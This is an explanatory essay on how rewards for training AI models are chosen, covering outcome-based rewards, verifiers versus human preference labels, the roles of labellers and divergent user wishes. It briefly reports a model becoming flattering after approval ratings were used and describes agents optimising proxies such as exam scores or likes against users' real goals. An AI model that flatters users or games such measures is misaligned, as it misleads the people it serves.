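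A general assistant can't pursue one fixed measure for everyone, so Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide the reward. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and choose or combine signals to suit the user's goal. The user's feedback would then correct the network.

Suppose someone asks for help getting fitter. Plan A adds 4,000 steps a day but cuts sleep by an hour, and plan B adds 2,000 steps and doesn't change sleep. If 1,000 steps and an hour of sleep each count for one point, plan A scores 3 and plan B scores 2. If an hour of sleep counts for three points, plan A scores 1 and plan B still scores 2. A fitness tracker can record both steps and sleep, but it can't determine how many steps an hour of sleep is worth to this person. If the user follows plan A and reports being exhausted, the network should give sleep more weight.

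Silver and Sutton describe a two-level optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measured signals below it. They expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of learning without people. People would make far fewer judgements, but they would still decide whether the agent had done what they wanted.

Some reward signals are also unreliable even though they come from the world. Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes likes, which resemble the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added before GPT-4o became too flattering. They argue that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error once it causes concern, though they concede there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". This works best when the user notices the harm, and someone who enjoys flattery may report being satisfied for months.

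Waiting for consequences can also put people at risk. For advice about a drug dose, a reward grounded in the outcome would require a patient to take the dose, and experts judge such advice beforehand partly so that patients don't have to test it. Records of past patients or a simulation could help, but someone would have to decide whether to trust them.

The successes Silver and Sutton cite come mostly from games, formal mathematics and other tasks with a clear goal. Their case for everyday assistance would be stronger if an agent trained on outcomes, with only occasional feedback from users, served people better over several months than an agent trained on expert ratings. If users had to keep correcting the reward, training on outcomes would reduce the need for human judgement much less than Silver and Sutton expect.

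### Different rewards for different goals

Lambert treats the two methods as complementary. He contrasts his prime-number problem with a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative one gives up. Scoring that explanation requires judging its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness.

In *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject, Lambert says that SFT teaches the question-and-answer format, preference training changes responses as a whole, and RLVR improves performance on verifiable questions. Developers can also add a preference score to a verifier's reward, but he notes that most leave it out for mathematics and code.

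This is a claim about which tools work, so experiments can test it. The controlled comparisons support it so far, since no run trained with a verifier matched preference training on chat, and preference rewards often made models worse at following checkable instructions. DeepSeek similarly limited its hopes for pure RL to tasks that a verifier can evaluate.

Some tasks that seem to need human judgement can be scored with a test instead. An explanation of opportunity cost can be tested by whether a student who reads it can work out the opportunity cost in a new case, and an explanation of the Moon landing can be tested by asking a six-year-old a few questions afterwards. When a student dislikes a demanding explanation but learns more from it, the test result is a better guide than approval. If a model trained on everyday prompts with such measures, and no preference reward, satisfied people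 as well as current chat models do, the case for a separate preference stage would be weak.

### When approval is part of success

A joke that amuses nobody has failed, whatever its other merits. For requests such as writing a joke, people's approval seems to be part of what success means, so a verifier could only collect people's reactions or predict them. This claim is stronger than Lambert's because it would remain true however good the tools became.

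This argument applies to fewer requests than it may seem to, partly because the approval has to come from the right person. A condolence letter should comfort the friend who receives it. The user who asked for the letter, or a labeller, may like a version that hurts the friend, so their approval is only evidence of how the letter will affect the friend.

Approval that depends on a mistake doesn't count either. Someone who likes financial advice because they expect it to make money hasn't got what they wanted if it loses money. One test is whether the person would withdraw their approval after learning more. An investor probably would, so the accuracy of the advice mattered all along, and a verifier might be able to check some of it. Someone who laughed at a joke could learn little that would show it wasn't funny to them.

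Even for jokes, a developer may not need new labels, because a model could learn to predict laughter from people's past reactions. But if the model predicts a laugh and the audience stays silent, the prediction is wrong, so human preferences are still the standard even when nobody consults a person during training.

### What labellers contribute

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers use labellers in three roles and often confuse those roles. A verifier could replace labellers much more easily in some of these roles than in others.

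In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, labellers apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. InstructGPT is the main example, because OpenAI's researchers chose labellers partly for agreeing with the researchers' own labels, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. Tone is a typical question for this role, since a company may decide for itself whether its product should sound excited or neutral.

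These labellers are the easiest to replace. If the designers can state what they want, they can write a program or a rubric, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded reasoning in a single language, and check its scores against their own on a sample of responses. This removes the labellers but still relies on the designers' judgement, and it works less well for preferences the designers can recognise but can't put into words.

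In the second role, labellers provide evidence, and what could replace them depends on what the evidence is about. Whether a drug dose is correct, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For questions like this, a reliable verifier should replace labellers wherever one exists, particularly since labellers often miss errors that are stated confidently. Someone still has to establish the correct dose, but a trial in patients is better evidence than a labeller's impression.

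Whether a community finds a word offensive is a fact about its members' views. A model could predict those views, but checking its predictions requires surveys or other records of what people think, and these go out of date. Coyne also points out that disagreement among labellers is useful information here. A developer who removes labellers for disagreeing with the majority would discard part of the information the survey was meant to collect.

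The third role Coyne describes for human judgement is authority. On some questions, reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. A representative group might then have the right to decide, somewhat like a small legislature. Its decision would bind the developer because of who made it, even if the developer thought it was wrong.

A verifier can't take over this role, however accurate it is. Even a perfect prediction of what a panel would decide doesn't have the panel's authority, just as a perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office. This is the clearest argument in principle for keeping people, but it supports very little of current practice. Coyne thinks labellers could have such authority only if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed to follow their decisions. The contractors who labelled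 data for InstructGPT met neither condition, so replacing them with an AI judge would not have removed any public authority.

People can also exercise authority without comparing responses. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group makes the contested decisions once by choosing written principles, and a language model applies them in many smaller decisions. But applying a principle such as "be fair" to a new case can raise the same disagreement again, so the group may need a way to review the model's decisions.

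Coyne recommends separate training pipelines for different qualities instead of one overall judgement of helpfulness. That would let a developer check a drug dose with a verifier and measure offensiveness with a survey. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh the scores when they conflict, and Coyne leaves open who that should be.

### Whose preferences count

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) shows how much people's wishes can differ. It analyses what the 1,500 participants in PRISM wrote when asked to describe, in a few sentences, how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

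People who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts or reliable sources, some wanted every side of a question, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought models suppressed. A verifier doesn't avoid this disagreement. One that checks answers against expert consensus applies the first group's definition, and the third group may regard its verdicts as censorship.

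Other wishes conflicted openly:

| Trait | Participants who mentioned it | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails on what the model will say | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

The last three columns show shares of those who mentioned the trait. Training against a single reward model could give nearly everyone the majority's choice, as with the short and long condolence letters.

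The percentages are rough. Answers averaged about 40 words, so a participant who didn't mention truth may have taken it for granted, and two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale identified what a single reward would have to reconcile, but they did not train a reward model, so they could not measure how badly it would fail.

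They also read 50 of the participants' conversations with models. Only 12 of the responses they identified contained factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, emotions, or political and moral questions. Twice, a participant picked the response with the most mistakes, although participants most often asked for truth. The sample is small, but it illustrates both sides of the argument. A fact-checker would have caught errors that users missed, but would have had nothing to check in most of the conversations.

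Some of the disagreement doesn't need a single answer. Many participants distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked". Once a user states a preference, it becomes an instruction, and a verifier or a judge with a rubric can often check whether the model followed it. Someone still has to choose the default for users who state no preference and decide which requests the model should refuse.

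### Choosing what to measure

Developers can therefore extend verification well beyond mathematics and code by measuring what a response leads to, but somebody has to choose the measure. Silver and Sutton give the example of a user who asks for help learning Spanish. Exam results are an objective measure, and an agent could train on them for a long time. But if the user wanted to talk to a grandmother in Mexico, even accurately marked exams could reward the agent for grammar drills that raise the score but leave the user unable to hold a conversation.

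People also chose the measure in Go, by settling the rules. They had to choose it only once, because players agree on what counts as a win and a program can't win in a way that defeats the purpose of the game. With the Spanish tutor, someone has to notice that the exam no longer measures what the user cares about and replace it, perhaps with a recorded conversation that a native speaker rates. That rating is still human feedback, although this approach takes far fewer human judgements than comparing thousands of lessons.
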